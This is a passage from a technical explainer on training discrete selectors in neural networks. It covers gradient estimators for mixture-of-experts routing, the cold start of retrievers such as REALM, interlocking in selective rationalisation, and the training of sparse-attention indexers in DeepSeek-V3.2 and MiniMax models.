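The exact gradient is also small when $p$ is small, so running both options and applying the exact formula would help little. If both options can be run, it makes more sense to train the selector directly towards the better one. The loss $-\log p$ raises the better option's logit with a gradient of magnitude $1-p$, which is 0.999 at $p = 0.001$.

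### Straight-through estimators

REINFORCE uses only the value of the loss, but a neural network also provides the slope of the loss, the direction in which a change in the output would lower it. Straight-through estimators use this slope. The system still makes a hard choice, but the backward pass, which computes the gradient, treats that choice as if it were the smooth softmax probabilities, so a gradient can reach every score.

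Wang and Bui explain what this approximation does. The exact gradient depends on how much the loss $\ell$ would change if option $i$ replaced the sampled option $j$. Writing $h_i$ and $h_j$ for their outputs, the straight-through estimator extends a straight line from the sampled option:

$$\ell(h_i) - \ell(h_j) \approx \ell'(h_j)\,(h_i - h_j)$$

This is exact if the loss is linear. In the two-option example above, it gives 0.09 on every sample. With a curved loss, it can point the wrong way. Suppose the loss is $(h-1)^2$, option A outputs 0 and option B outputs 3. A's loss is 1 and B's is 4, so switching from A to B raises the loss by 3. But the slope at A is −2, so the linear estimate of the change is $-2\times 3 = -6$, and each sample of A pushes the selector towards B, the worse option. Each sample of B pushes it towards A twice as strongly. The average gradient on B's logit is $p(1-p)(18p-6)$,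 where $p$ is B's probability, so training settles at $p = 1/3$ instead of 0, and more samples won't correct this error.

ReinMax, a newer estimator in the same family, reduces the bias by averaging the slopes at both ends. In this example the slopes are −2 and 4, so their average is 1, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct answer, 3. However, ReinMax's gradient estimates have higher variance. In a network that Wang and Bui trained to compress data into discrete codes, the standard deviation of the gradient was 7.4 with ReinMax and 2.7 with the plain straight-through estimator.

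All these estimators need $h_i$ for the options that the selector did not sample. In *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training*, Liu, Gao and Chen (2023) object that this requires running every expert, which loses the computational savings that a mixture of experts is meant to provide.

*DenseMixer* (2025) runs all the experts forward during fine-tuning, where short training runs limit the extra computation, but computes no parameter updates for the inactive ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this multiplied the computation per layer by 1.46 and lengthened training by about 30%. The average score on nine mathematics, science and coding benchmarks rose by 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on how the model sampled its answers. In a test on OLMoE-1B-7B, the average score was 35.4 with ordinary training, 36.1 when all experts ran but the gradient stayed the ordinary one, and 38.4 with the full method, so most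 of the gain came from the better gradient.

DenseMixer lets the router compare the experts it chose with those it didn't, but leaves the inactive experts untrained. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) address this by keeping two experts in each layer permanently active, so that these two learn from every token. The router still sets their weights. Fine-tuned this way, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.2 on four hard benchmarks, against 67.3 with DenseMixer.

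But the router already used the two permanent experts consistently, and the method pushes rarely used experts further towards inactivity. In pruning tests, He and colleagues had found that rarely used experts matter, since keeping only the top 75% of experts still reduced performance by more than 10%. They intend the permanent experts to take over the rarely used experts' knowledge. Their method therefore suits an engineer who wants a good fine-tuned model, but it does little to show what a neglected expert could have become.

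### Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Another approach makes the choice itself slightly soft. If a program adds independent random noise $\epsilon_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the highest total, it picks option $i$ with exactly its softmax probability. The Gumbel-softmax estimator keeps the noise but replaces "pick the highest" with another softmax:

$$z_i = \frac{e^{(s_i+\epsilon_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j+\epsilon_j)/\tau}}$$

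The temperature $\tau$ sets how soft the choice is. Near zero, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, as in a real choice, but the gradient estimates vary widely. At high temperatures the estimates vary little, but they are biased because they are computed for a system that blends its options, while the deployed system picks one. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) shows that this bias builds up over a chain of choices. At $\tau = 1$, individual estimates cluster tightly, but their average moves further from the true gradient with every step of the simulation. A language model with dozens of routing layers also makes its choices in a chain, so it may have the same problem.

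Like soft mixing, the method also gives low-weight options only a faint signal. Friede and Niepert (2021), in *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs*, prove that

$$\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}\Big| \le \frac{\sqrt2}{\tau}\,\Big\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\Big\|\,z_j$$

With $\tau = 1$, an option whose relaxed weight is 0.001 gets at most 0.0014 of the gradient from the loss, however good it is. Friede and Niepert saw this effect in a network learning to add handwritten digits. The network put images of two different digits into one category and left another category unused. The gradient for the unused category stayed close to zero until the network began to use it, and accuracy then jumped.

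They propose two remedies. The first multiplies the noise by a factor that grows during training, which spreads the samples more evenly across the options. The digit network never got above 70% accuracy with fixed settings, but growing noise moved it off its plateaus earlier and more reliably than the usual practice of lowering the temperature. This remedy is a form of exploration, and it works because it changes which options the network tries. The second remedy lets the signal bypass the discrete step at random, often at first and never by the end, so the earlier parts of the network get a gradient while the choice is still poor.

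### Estimators that run only the chosen experts

SparseMixer, the method of Liu and colleagues, estimates how the loss would change if the sampled expert's output were replaced with zero rather than with another expert's output. This means it only has to run the sampled expert.

In the earlier example, B's output of 3 gives a loss of 4, and an output of zero gives a loss of 1, so B raises the loss by 3. The slope at B's full output is 4, and multiplying it by the output would estimate a rise of $4 \times 3 = 12$. SparseMixer instead uses the slope at the halfway point, 1.5, where the slope is 1 and the estimate is $1 \times 3 = 3$. To measure this slope during training, the network halves the sampled expert's output whenever that expert isn't the router's first choice.

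Liu and colleagues applied SparseMixer to Switch Transformer, a model that uses one expert per token, and training converged up to twice as fast. They also found that sampling freely from all the experts made the model much worse, so they set an expert's probability to zero when its score falls too far below the best one. SparseMixer therefore gives the router better information about experts with scores close to the best, but those with much lower scores are still never chosen. *DenseMixer* adds that the method requires much more computation when a model uses eight or more experts per token.

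Default MoE, which Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced, replaces each missing output with a guess. It keeps a running average $\hat E_i$ of every expert's past outputs and computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\times\begin{cases}E_i(x) & \text{if expert } i \text{ is in the top } k\\ \hat E_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

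The router then gets a gradient for every expert with almost no extra computation. Panda and colleagues argue that the guesses are right on average, because the difference between an expert's output and its mean output averages to zero. But the gradient multiplies that difference by a term that also varies from token to token, so the errors need not cancel. If an expert outputs +1 on half the tokens and −1 on the other half, its average is zero, and the router cannot learn from that average that the expert would help with the first half. The running average also covers only the tokens that the router sent to the expert, and it is the poorest guess for the experts that the router uses least. If the router has sent an expert mostly Thai tokens, for example, the method still uses the average output on those tokens as its guess for a German token.

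Panda and colleagues trained models with 1.96 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. Default MoE needed 9% fewer tokens than the baseline to reach a target level of performance. When the models used one of eight experts, Default MoE averaged 47.9 over 13 benchmarks and the baseline averaged 46.9. When they used four of 32, the averages were 49.5 and 49.4. The standard error of each average was 0.4, so the second difference is negligible. Default MoE also made training more stable, which allowed a higher learning rate.

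ProbMoE, from Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMoE*, samples a whole set of $k$ experts for each token. Every expert has its own inclusion probability, and the method considers only the outcomes in which exactly $k$ experts are in. Suppose that $k = 2$ and that experts A, B and C have inclusion probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The three possible pairs then have the relative weights

$$AB: 0.8\times0.6\times0.8 = 0.384,\quad AC: 0.8\times0.4\times0.2 = 0.064,\quad BC: 0.2\times0.6\times0.2 = 0.024$$

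Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 81%, 14% and 5%. C is therefore in the set 19% of the time, whereas top-2 selection would never use it. With many experts there are too many sets to list, but a recursion computes each expert's selection probability in about $N \times k$ steps. ProbMoE passes the gradient through these selection probabilities, as a smooth substitute for the hard choice.

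The substitute is still biased. Zhao and colleagues measured the error on an artificial task with only 252 possible sets, so that they could compute the true gradient. ProbMoE's average error was 0.097 and DenseMixer's was 0.135, but the results varied so much between runs that the two ranges overlap widely.

In fine-tuning, ProbMoE used nearly the same time and memory per step as ordinary training. The table gives scores for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which picks four of 60 experts.

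| Router training | School maths | Law | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | 38.7 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 28.3 |
| Router frozen, rest trained | 53.4 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 38.3 |
| Ordinary top-k gradient | 53.3 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| SparseMixer | 1.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Default MoE | 51.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 | 38.4 |
| DenseMixer | 55.0 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 41.0 |
| ProbMoE | 53.3 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 44.4 |

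Freezing the router worked at least as well as training it with the ordinary gradient on three of the four tasks, so a poor gradient for the selector can be worse than none. SparseMixer ruined a model that already worked. SparseMixer and Default MoE were both designed for training from scratch, so the table is a poor guide to how either performs in that setting.

ProbMoE's lead also calls for some caution. Each of the last three columns is based on 100 test items graded by another language model, and Zhao and colleagues sometimes trained ProbMoE for longer because its random routing slowed convergence. A separate test on OLMoE-1B-7B gives firmer support. ProbMoE scored 50.2% on school mathematics, and the score fell to 46.6% when it kept its sampling but used DenseMixer's gradient.

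### Hybrid gradients for sets of candidates

Gong and colleagues start from the loss the system actually incurs when it uses a set $I$ of $k$ candidates. They draw the set one candidate at a time without replacement. If A, B and C have softmax probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, drawing A and then B has probability $0.5\times0.3/0.5 = 0.30$, and drawing B and then A has probability $0.3\times0.5/0.7 \approx 0.21$. The set {A, B} therefore has probability 0.51. Sampling items independently could pick the same item twice, which sampling whole sets avoids.

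The objective is the average loss over these sets, $\sum_I \pi_\theta(I)\,\ell_\theta(I)$. The selector's parameters $\theta$ enter it twice, since the scores decide both which set comes up and how much weight each member gets. The product rule and the log-derivative identity therefore give two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta = \mathbb E_{I\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\underbrace{(\ell_\theta(I)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(I)}_{\text{policy term}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\,\ell_\theta(I)}_{\text{supervised term}}\Big]$$

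The policy term is REINFORCE applied to sets, and it trains the selector in what to select. How the selector weighs what it has selected is trained by the supervised term, which is the ordinary gradient within the sampled set. Most earlier methods drop or approximate the policy term because it is noisy. Gong and colleagues instead multiply it by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the gradient is unbiased but noisy, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the supervised term remains.

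Their convergence proof shows how the best value depends on the noise. If $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the policy term, $R$ bounds its true size and $T$ is the number of training steps, the value that gives the tightest guarantee for their objective is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{3R^2}{2\sigma^2/\sqrt T + 3R^2}$$

Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 10,000 times $R^2$. Then $\lambda^*$ is about 0.02 for 25,000 steps and 0.19 for 2.5 million, because longer training averages out more noise. In practice nobody knows $\sigma$ and $R$, so Gong and colleagues suggest watching the first few steps and dividing $\lambda$ by ten until the policy term no longer dominates the supervised one.

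The proof guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. The gradient is also small when the selector almost never chooses a good option, as in the two-option example, where it is 0.000999. The theorem therefore does not rule out the selector settling permanently on a wrong option.

The first experiment is the artificial regression task with three known correct items. The table shows the percentage of the time each method ranked the right item first.

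| Method | 64 items | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top-3 | 89.0 | 66.7 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Top-3 with random noise | 80.8 | 64.5 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| SparseMixer | 86.6 | 73.9 | 46.8 | 27.0 |
| Default MoE | 80.1 | 53.5 | 68.6 | 41.4 |
| Sampled sets, $\lambda = 0$ | 89.9 | 80.0 | 61.2 | 11.9 |
| Sampled sets, best $\lambda$ | 91.0 | 84.5 | 66.8 | 47.6 |

With 64 items, the choice of method hardly matters. With 512, plain top-3 selection does little better than guessing, and adding the policy term to sampling quadruples its accuracy. Default MoE does best by a small margin at 256 items, partly because each item in this task is a fixed vector, so the running average of each item is exact. The average would not be exact for an expert whose output depends on the token.

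In the second experiment, a keyword search found up to 32 Wikipedia passages for each query, and a trainable reranker picked three for a frozen language model to read. With 32 passages and Qwen-2.5-1.5B as the reader, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was 26.5% with the untrained reranker, 30.8% with top-3 training, 32.4% with sampled sets and $\lambda = 0$, and 33.6% with the full method. An older method that used only a policy gradient and sampled documents independently also reached 30.8%. On TriviaQA, the full method scored 66.2% and top-3 training 61.9%.

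The full method also had the best perplexity, at 7.15 against 7.64 for top-3 training. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. But the full method's perplexity had been 6.39 with a pool of only eight passages. A perfect selector would never do worse with a larger pool, since it could ignore the added passages, so even the best of these rerankers was choosing some passages badly.

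In the third experiment, on expert routing, the researchers trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia text, with three experts per token. With 128 experts, the best $\lambda$ beat $\lambda = 0$ by 2.0 perplexity points and $\lambda = 1$ by 7.0, according to the paper's text. (Its detailed results list 71.84 for the best $\lambda$ and 74.39 for $\lambda = 0$, a gap of 2.55.) Because of noise, the unbiased gradient ($\lambda = 1$) did worse than leaving out the policy term ($\lambda = 0$).

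The change from 8 to 128 experts is more informative. With plain top-3 routing, the perplexity improved only from 86.3 to 85.8. With sampled sets and $\lambda = 0$ it improved from 84.8 to 74.4, and with the best $\lambda$ from 84.1 to 71.8. Most of the improvement came from sampling, which tries experts outside the top three, and the policy term added a smaller amount. The same holds for the retrieval results on Natural Questions, but not for the regression task with 512 items, where the policy term contributed most.

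These models were tiny, with one or two mixture-of-experts layers and 64 numbers to represent each token. Scale could hurt the policy term in particular, because the method multiplies a single loss by the log-probabilities of the choices in every layer. Each layer's estimate therefore includes noise from the choices in all the other layers, and large models have dozens of layers. The number of experts per token is another obstacle, because the formula for a set's probability sums over every order in which its members could have been drawn. There are 6 orders for three experts and 40,320 for eight, so a large model would need a faster way to compute the probability, such as ProbMoE's recursion for its own distribution over sets.

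### Choosing an estimator

Before comparing estimators, an engineer should check coverage, meaning how often sampling reaches the good options. If the selector picks good options with probability $p$, then $B$ samples will include $Bp$ of them on average. When $Bp$ is far below one, no estimator that relies on sampling will help until the engineer raises $p$, by forcing some inputs through the neglected options or by training the selector on labelled examples. When $Bp$ is large enough, the choice of estimator depends on the pool of options, how much compute it takes to run extra candidates, and how much bias is acceptable.

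| Candidates | Running extra ones | Acceptable bias | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Cheap | None | Run them all and use the exact gradient, or train directly towards the best |
| Dozens to hundreds | Affordable for a short run | Some | A straight-through estimator such as DenseMixer |
| Dozens to hundreds | Too expensive | Some | ProbMoE, or a hybrid gradient with a small $\lambda$ |
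| Dozens to hundreds | Too expensive, and random routing is undesirable | More | Default MoE |
| Too many to list, such as all possible answers | One at a time | None | REINFORCE with a baseline and many samples |

The third row has the least evidence for large models. ProbMoE's results come from fine-tuning, and the results for hybrid gradients in expert routing come from the tiny models. An engineer training a large mixture of experts from scratch might therefore start with Default MoE, which Panda and colleagues tested at nearly two billion parameters, although its approximations are least accurate for the least-used experts. The last row applies whenever the reward has no usable slope, because every other method in the table except the exact gradient needs one for at least part of its estimate.

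An engineer can also measure an estimator's errors before a long run. Wang and Bui froze a model and a batch of data, computed the exact gradient by running every option, and compared it with 1,024 estimates. In a large model, the engineer can do the same for one layer, using a smaller pool of candidates that includes some neglected ones. If individual estimates vary widely but their average points in the right direction, larger batches will help. If the average points in the wrong direction, as it did for options A and B, the engineer needs a different estimator.

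## Starting up a retriever or an attention selector

Every estimator in that table needs a loss that depends on what the selector picks. That dependence can disappear when a selector trains alongside a reader, the model that uses its picks. An untrained selector returns mostly irrelevant text, which the reader does best to ignore. Once the reader ignores whatever it gets, a good pick lowers the loss no more than a bad one, so the selector gets no training signal.

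### REALM's cold start

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, gave an early and clear account of this loop. REALM is a language model that looks up Wikipedia passages while it learns to fill in missing words. Its retriever scores each passage $z$ for the input $x$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p(z \mid x)$. The reader predicts the missing words $y$ from the input and one passage, so the overall probability of the right answer is

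$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\,p(z \mid x)$$

Training raises the logarithm of this probability, which pushes each passage's score by

$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z,x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right]p(z \mid x)$$

As with a router's experts, a passage's score rises if it does better than the average. In the following example, the average is 0.26.

| Passage | Retriever's probability | Reader's probability of the right answer | Push on the score | Push if the reader ignores passages |
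|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.14 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.07 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.21 | 0 |

A reader that ignores the passages gives the right answer the same probability with all three. The fraction is then one, so the retriever gets no gradient even from the passages it picked. Guu and colleagues call this a "vicious cycle".

REALM also has an ordinary selection step. It has 13 million passages to choose from, so during this training it sums over only eight candidates, including an empty document for words that need no lookup. Guu and colleagues consider this reasonable if most passages have a probability near zero. But the retriever can also wrongly give a useful passage a probability near zero. In the example, if C is left out of the sum, the remaining passages, A and B, are equally useful, so no score changes.

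They address the cold start by first training the retriever on the inverse cloze task, in which it gets a sentence and must find the document the sentence came from. The correct document is already known, so the retriever can learn without feedback from the reader. The reader starts from BERT, an existing language model, so it can already process text when the two begin training together.

After training on the inverse cloze task alone, REALM's retriever put the right answer in its top five passages for 13.9% of questions in a development set of real search queries. Joint training with the reader raised that to 38.5%. The ablations don't include a run without the inverse cloze task, so they don't show how bad a cold start would have been. The retriever also depends on training examples in which the reader needs the passage. REALM normally hides names and dates, which often have to be looked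 up. When it hid random words instead, many of which the reader can guess from the rest of the sentence, the share of questions fell from 38.5% to 24.2%.

The reranker that Gong and colleagues trained with hybrid gradients avoided the loop because its reader was already competent and stayed frozen.

### Interlocking

A reader can also become too dependent on a poor selection. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, studied selective rationalisation, in which a selector picks a short piece of a text and a predictor classifies the text from that piece alone. The piece serves as an explanation, because the rest of the text cannot have influenced the predictor. Suppose the selector starts out picking the less informative of two sentences. The predictor gets good at using that sentence and stays bad at using the other, so switching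 would raise the loss. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking and illustrate it with these losses:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1. But when the loss is 2, switching only the selector or only the predictor increases it.

Trying the better sentence now and then doesn't solve this. Let the selector pick sentence 1 with probability $\pi$, and let training always find the better of the two predictors for that $\pi$. The average loss is

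$$L(\pi) = \min\big(20 - 19\pi,\; 2 + 8\pi\big)$$

This is 2 at $\pi = 0$, rises to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$ and falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. A selector that starts at $\pi = 0.5$ therefore drifts towards the worse sentence, even though it tries the better one half the time. The better sentence is judged unfairly, as a neglected expert is, because the predictor is fitted to the other sentence. Yu and colleagues prove the general result. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selection probabilities. The loss with the best predictor is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave and can have many local minima at which the selector always makes the same choice.

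"Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization" uses beer reviews that rate aroma and palate to provoke interlocking. The first sentence of a review usually describes the beer's appearance and is the right choice in at most 0.5% of test cases. The experiment trains the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data, then trains the whole system. The paper proposes A2R as a remedy for interlocking.

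| Aspect and passes | Standard: picks first sentence | Standard: accuracy | A2R: picks first sentence | A2R: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 14.5% | 82.6% | 10.4% | 84.5% |
| Aroma, 15 | 31.2% | 80.4% | 35.7% | 81.8% |
| Aroma, 20 | 80.5% | 76.8% | 41.5% | 80.0% |
| Palate, 10 | 63.9% | 77.3% | 27.5% | 82.8% |
| Palate, 15 | 83.1% | 77.1% | 58.0% | 80.9% |
| Palate, 20 | 100.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% | 76.7% |

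Accuracy is a poor indicator of this problem. On aroma, the share of cases in which the standard system picked the first sentence rose from 14.5% to 80.5%, but its accuracy fell by only about six points, probably because a reviewer who likes a beer's appearance often likes its aroma too.

A2R adds a second predictor that reads the whole text with soft weights. The selector learns through this predictor, and a penalty keeps the two predictors' answers close. This usually helped, but when the researchers removed the penalty and trained the selector through the soft predictor alone, it still picked the first sentence 97.3% of the time (last row of the table). They suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small to have any effect.

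These experiments forced a bad start. On unmodified reviews, A2R raised the agreement between the selected words and human annotations (the F1 score) from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma, and made no real difference for appearance. Interlocking therefore also occurs, in a milder form, when no bad start is forced.

### How DeepSeek and MiniMax choose what to attend to

Language models that read very long texts now contain selectors of this kind. In an attention layer, the model compares the current token with every earlier token, gives each a weight, and mixes their information in proportion to those weights. Each layer does this soft mixing many times in parallel, in units called heads. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so sparse attention picks a few earlier tokens and mixes only those.

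*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the design that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses in the model of that name. According to Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, the GLM-5 family of models uses it too. A small network, the indexer, gives every earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\big)$$

The indexer computes the vectors $q$ and the weights $w$ from the current token, and the vector $k$ from the earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer attends only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which make up 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

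The language-modelling loss (the model's error in predicting the next token) can't train the indexer through a hard top-$k$ choice. DeepSeek therefore uses the model's own attention as a teacher. Let $p_s$ be the share of attention that token $s$ gets across all heads, and let $q_s$ be the softmax of the indexer's scores. The matching loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree:

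$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_s p_s\log\frac{p_s}{q_s}, \qquad \text{push on the score of token } s = p_s - q_s$$

The indexer's score for a token rises if the token gets more attention than the indexer predicted.

DeepSeek started from a model that already had full attention. During a warm-up of 1,000 steps, DeepSeek froze the model, left full attention on, and trained the indexer to match that attention. It then switched on top-$k$ selection and trained everything for another 15,000 steps.

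*MiniMax Sparse Attention* selects blocks of 128 tokens, which suits graphics processors better than scattered single tokens. The layer works as follows:

1. A small index branch scores every earlier token by multiplying an index query with an index key.
2. Each block takes the highest score among its tokens, so a single relevant token can bring in its whole block.
3. The layer keeps 16 blocks. One is always the block that contains the current token, and the others are those with the highest scores.
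4. The main branch computes ordinary attention over the tokens in these blocks, of which there are at most 2,048.
5. During training, a KL loss pulls the index branch's distribution towards the main branch's attention.

The main model has 64 heads in four groups, and each group makes its own selection.

Both designs use gradient detachment so that the matching loss updates only the indexer. Without it, the loss would also update the main model through the token vectors they share. MiniMax also warms up its indexer under full attention, which takes the first 40 billion of 3 trillion training tokens when the model is trained from scratch.

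### What MiniMax's pilot experiments showed

MiniMax tested these choices on a pilot model with 10.53 billion parameters, of which 1.47 billion are active for each token. The first experiment compared training signals for the index branch, with sparse attention from the first step. The researchers had the branch produce its own attention output and added it to the layer's output so that the language-modelling loss could reach the branch.

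With the language-modelling signal alone, the model kept its ability on short texts but was poor at retrieving information from long ones. The index branch was learning to produce a useful output, but the loss did not directly reward it for choosing the right blocks. With the matching loss alone and no added output, retrieval improved but performance on short texts got worse. Using both gave the best balance between retrieval and short-text performance.

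*MiniMax Sparse Attention* concludes that the added output had mainly supplied an early training signal. The researchers had first attributed the weakness on short texts to the attention capacity lost when they removed that output. In a later full-scale experiment with a warm-up, however, the version without it scored higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (67.3 versus 66.4), and on RULER-32K, a retrieval test with long inputs (80.4 versus 79.7). It scored slightly lower on mathematics. The final design uses the matching loss alone. These results fit the idea of a cold start, but they don't test training from scratch because the later experiment continued training an existing model.

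The second experiment removed gradient detachment. When the matching loss had a large weight, its gradients sometimes spiked, and the language-modelling loss diverged within a few hundred steps. With a smaller weight, training remained stable but scores on short texts slowly declined. According to the researchers, the main model can reduce the matching loss by simplifying its own attention, which makes the teacher easier to imitate without improving the selector. Detaching the gradients fixed both problems.

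The third experiment removed the warm-up, which worsened results on short texts and on long-context retrieval. In an untrained model, attention is spread widely and sharpens quickly in the first few hundred steps. Without a warm-up, the indexer has to learn to match this changing attention while its own selections are nearly random. The main branch then receives uninformative tokens, learns less from them and gives the indexer a worse training signal. REALM's ablations lacked this direct comparison, although the evidence here comes from one pilot model and a different kind of selector.

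### What the indexer stops learning after warm-up

Once sparse training begins, both designs compute the matching loss only over the selected tokens. If the indexer selects passages A and B, the loss excludes passage C, even if full attention would give C most of its weight.

| Passage | Full attention | Indexer's probability | Push, all passages | Push, A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.52 | −0.32 | 0 |
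| B | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.16 | 0 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.22 | +0.48 | 0 |

Both distributions become two-thirds and one-third when restricted to A and B. The matching loss is therefore zero, its best possible value, even though the selection misses 70% of the attention. An engineer who monitored only this loss would wrongly conclude that the indexer was perfect.

In DeepSeek's continued training, the indexer was trained against full attention for 2.1 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the total, and with the restricted loss for the other 943.7 billion. The main model also loses feedback. *SSA* (2025) points out that a dropped token's key, the vector that attention compares with the current token, gets zero gradient at that step. Updates to shared parameters can still change how the model treats dropped tokens, for better or worse.

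So far, the benchmarks show little harm. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no substantial loss of performance against the full-attention model it started from. MiniMax extended a converted model to long texts and compared it with full attention at 128,000 tokens. On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, the converted model scored 45.9 and full attention scored 46.5. On RULER, the scores were 72.1 and 72.0. The largest drop on HELMET, from 34.6 to 32.5, was in reranking and answering from retrieved documents, where one would expect wrongly dropped passages to matter. These averages could easily hide a rare but serious omission.

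Extending the loss to every token isn't automatically better either. In *SpotAttention*, Ahmad and Yun (2026) trained selectors for frozen models with both versions of the loss. They measured how much of the selector's probability went to the top block, excluding the opening and most recent blocks, which their system always keeps. On Qwen3-4B, the top block received 72% with the full loss and 34% with the restricted one. On Qwen3.5-4B, it received 84% and 5%. The restricted version matched the teacher's spread much more closely. Their system uses the selector's probabilities to decide how many blocks to read, so it reads too few when the selector is overconfident, as it was with the full loss.

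This result is surprising, because a selector that perfectly minimised the full loss would reproduce the teacher's spread. The training conditions were also much easier than DeepSeek's. The selectors kept half the context, compared with DeepSeek's 1.6%, so fewer useful passages could fall outside the loss, and the model was frozen, so it could not interlock with its selector. A system that always reads a fixed number of blocks needs only the right ranking, which an overconfident selector may still provide.

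### Comparing the selection with full attention

To find wrongly dropped passages, an auditor can take a sample of tokens, compute full attention for them in each layer and compare the result with the indexer's selection. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* uses two measures. Let $I^*$ be the $k$ blocks that full attention ranks highest, $\hat I$ the indexer's selection and $P_b$ the attention that block $b$ gets. Then

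$$\text{block recall} = \frac{|I^*\cap\hat I|}{|I^*|}, \qquad \text{score recall} = \frac{\sum_{b\in I^*\cap\hat I}P_b}{\sum_{b\in I^*}P_b}$$

Suppose the four best blocks get 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 of the attention. An indexer that misses any one of them has a block recall of 75%. Its score recall is 93% if it misses one of the 0.05 blocks, but 43% if it misses the 0.40 block.

An indexer's recall must be measured against the model's attention. *AttentionIndex* (2026), which speeds up the search for high-scoring tokens, defines recall as the fraction of the indexer's own top $k$ that the faster search recovers. This is the right measure for a search method, but it cannot detect the indexer's mistakes, because a token that the indexer wrongly scores low is also missing from the top $k$ used as the reference.

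Averages can also hide failures, because some blocks are easy to select. MiniMax found that every head it examined gave a substantial share of its attention to the first token, whatever the text contained, and that the indexer learned to select the opening block without being forced to. Recent tokens are easy to find as well. An auditor should therefore exclude the opening and local blocks, report the worst few per cent of cases and include questions whose answers lie far back in the text. Pooling the heads can hide a failure too, so *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures recall for each head.

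Low recall is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm. *SSA* argues that training with sparse attention does less to push irrelevant tokens' weights towards zero, so the model's full attention may favour tokens that don't matter. Interlocking could cause the opposite error, because a model that has adapted to its indexer's choices may give a useful passage little attention even when the passage is available. The forced-routing test for experts also applies to both cases, with a dropped block replacing the lowest-scoring selected one.

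When each layer makes its own selection, a passage that one layer drops can still be picked by a later one. Dilbaz and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in DeepSeek-V3.2 shared about 42% of the union of their selections, so roughly 41% of each layer's picks were absent from the next layer's. But selecting separately at every layer takes time. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's indexer took 61% of a layer's attention time at 128,000 tokens and 90% at a million. To save time, *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusing one layer's selection in the layers that follow. A passage that the first of these layers drops is then missing from all of them.

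### What full passes would cost

Another way to close the gap is to return to full attention from time to time and compute the matching loss over every token. According to MiniMax's formulas, processing a text of $N$ tokens takes its large model about $16{,}384N^2$ operations for full attention, $512N^2$ for the index branch and $67\text{ million}\times N$ for sparse attention. Each training pass runs the index branch plus either full or sparse attention. The table counts only the forward pass of attention.

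| Text length | Full pass relative to sparse pass | Added attention compute, 1% full passes | Added attention compute, 0.1% full passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 6.6 times | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 16.5 times | 15.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 million tokens | 29.3 times | 28.3% | 2.8% |

The increase in total training compute would be smaller, because the rest of the model uses the same amount of compute either way. The difference in running time may also be smaller. At a million tokens, MiniMax's sparse attention uses 28.4 times fewer operations than full attention but processes a prompt only 14.2 times faster.

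Computing full attention for only a sample of tokens would spread the same supervision over more texts. The indexer already scores every earlier token, so the only extra work is computing the teacher's attention weights. This takes about half the operations of full attention because it skips mixing the tokens' information. Doing it for one token in a thousand would add about 0.8% to the attention compute for a text of 128,000 tokens and still check about 130 tokens in every layer. *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (2026) trains an indexer on sampled tokens in this way, with full attention as the teacher. If the layer's output still comes from sparse attention, the indexer gets feedback on passages it dropped while the main model runs as usual.

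## When reinforcement learning never tries the right answer

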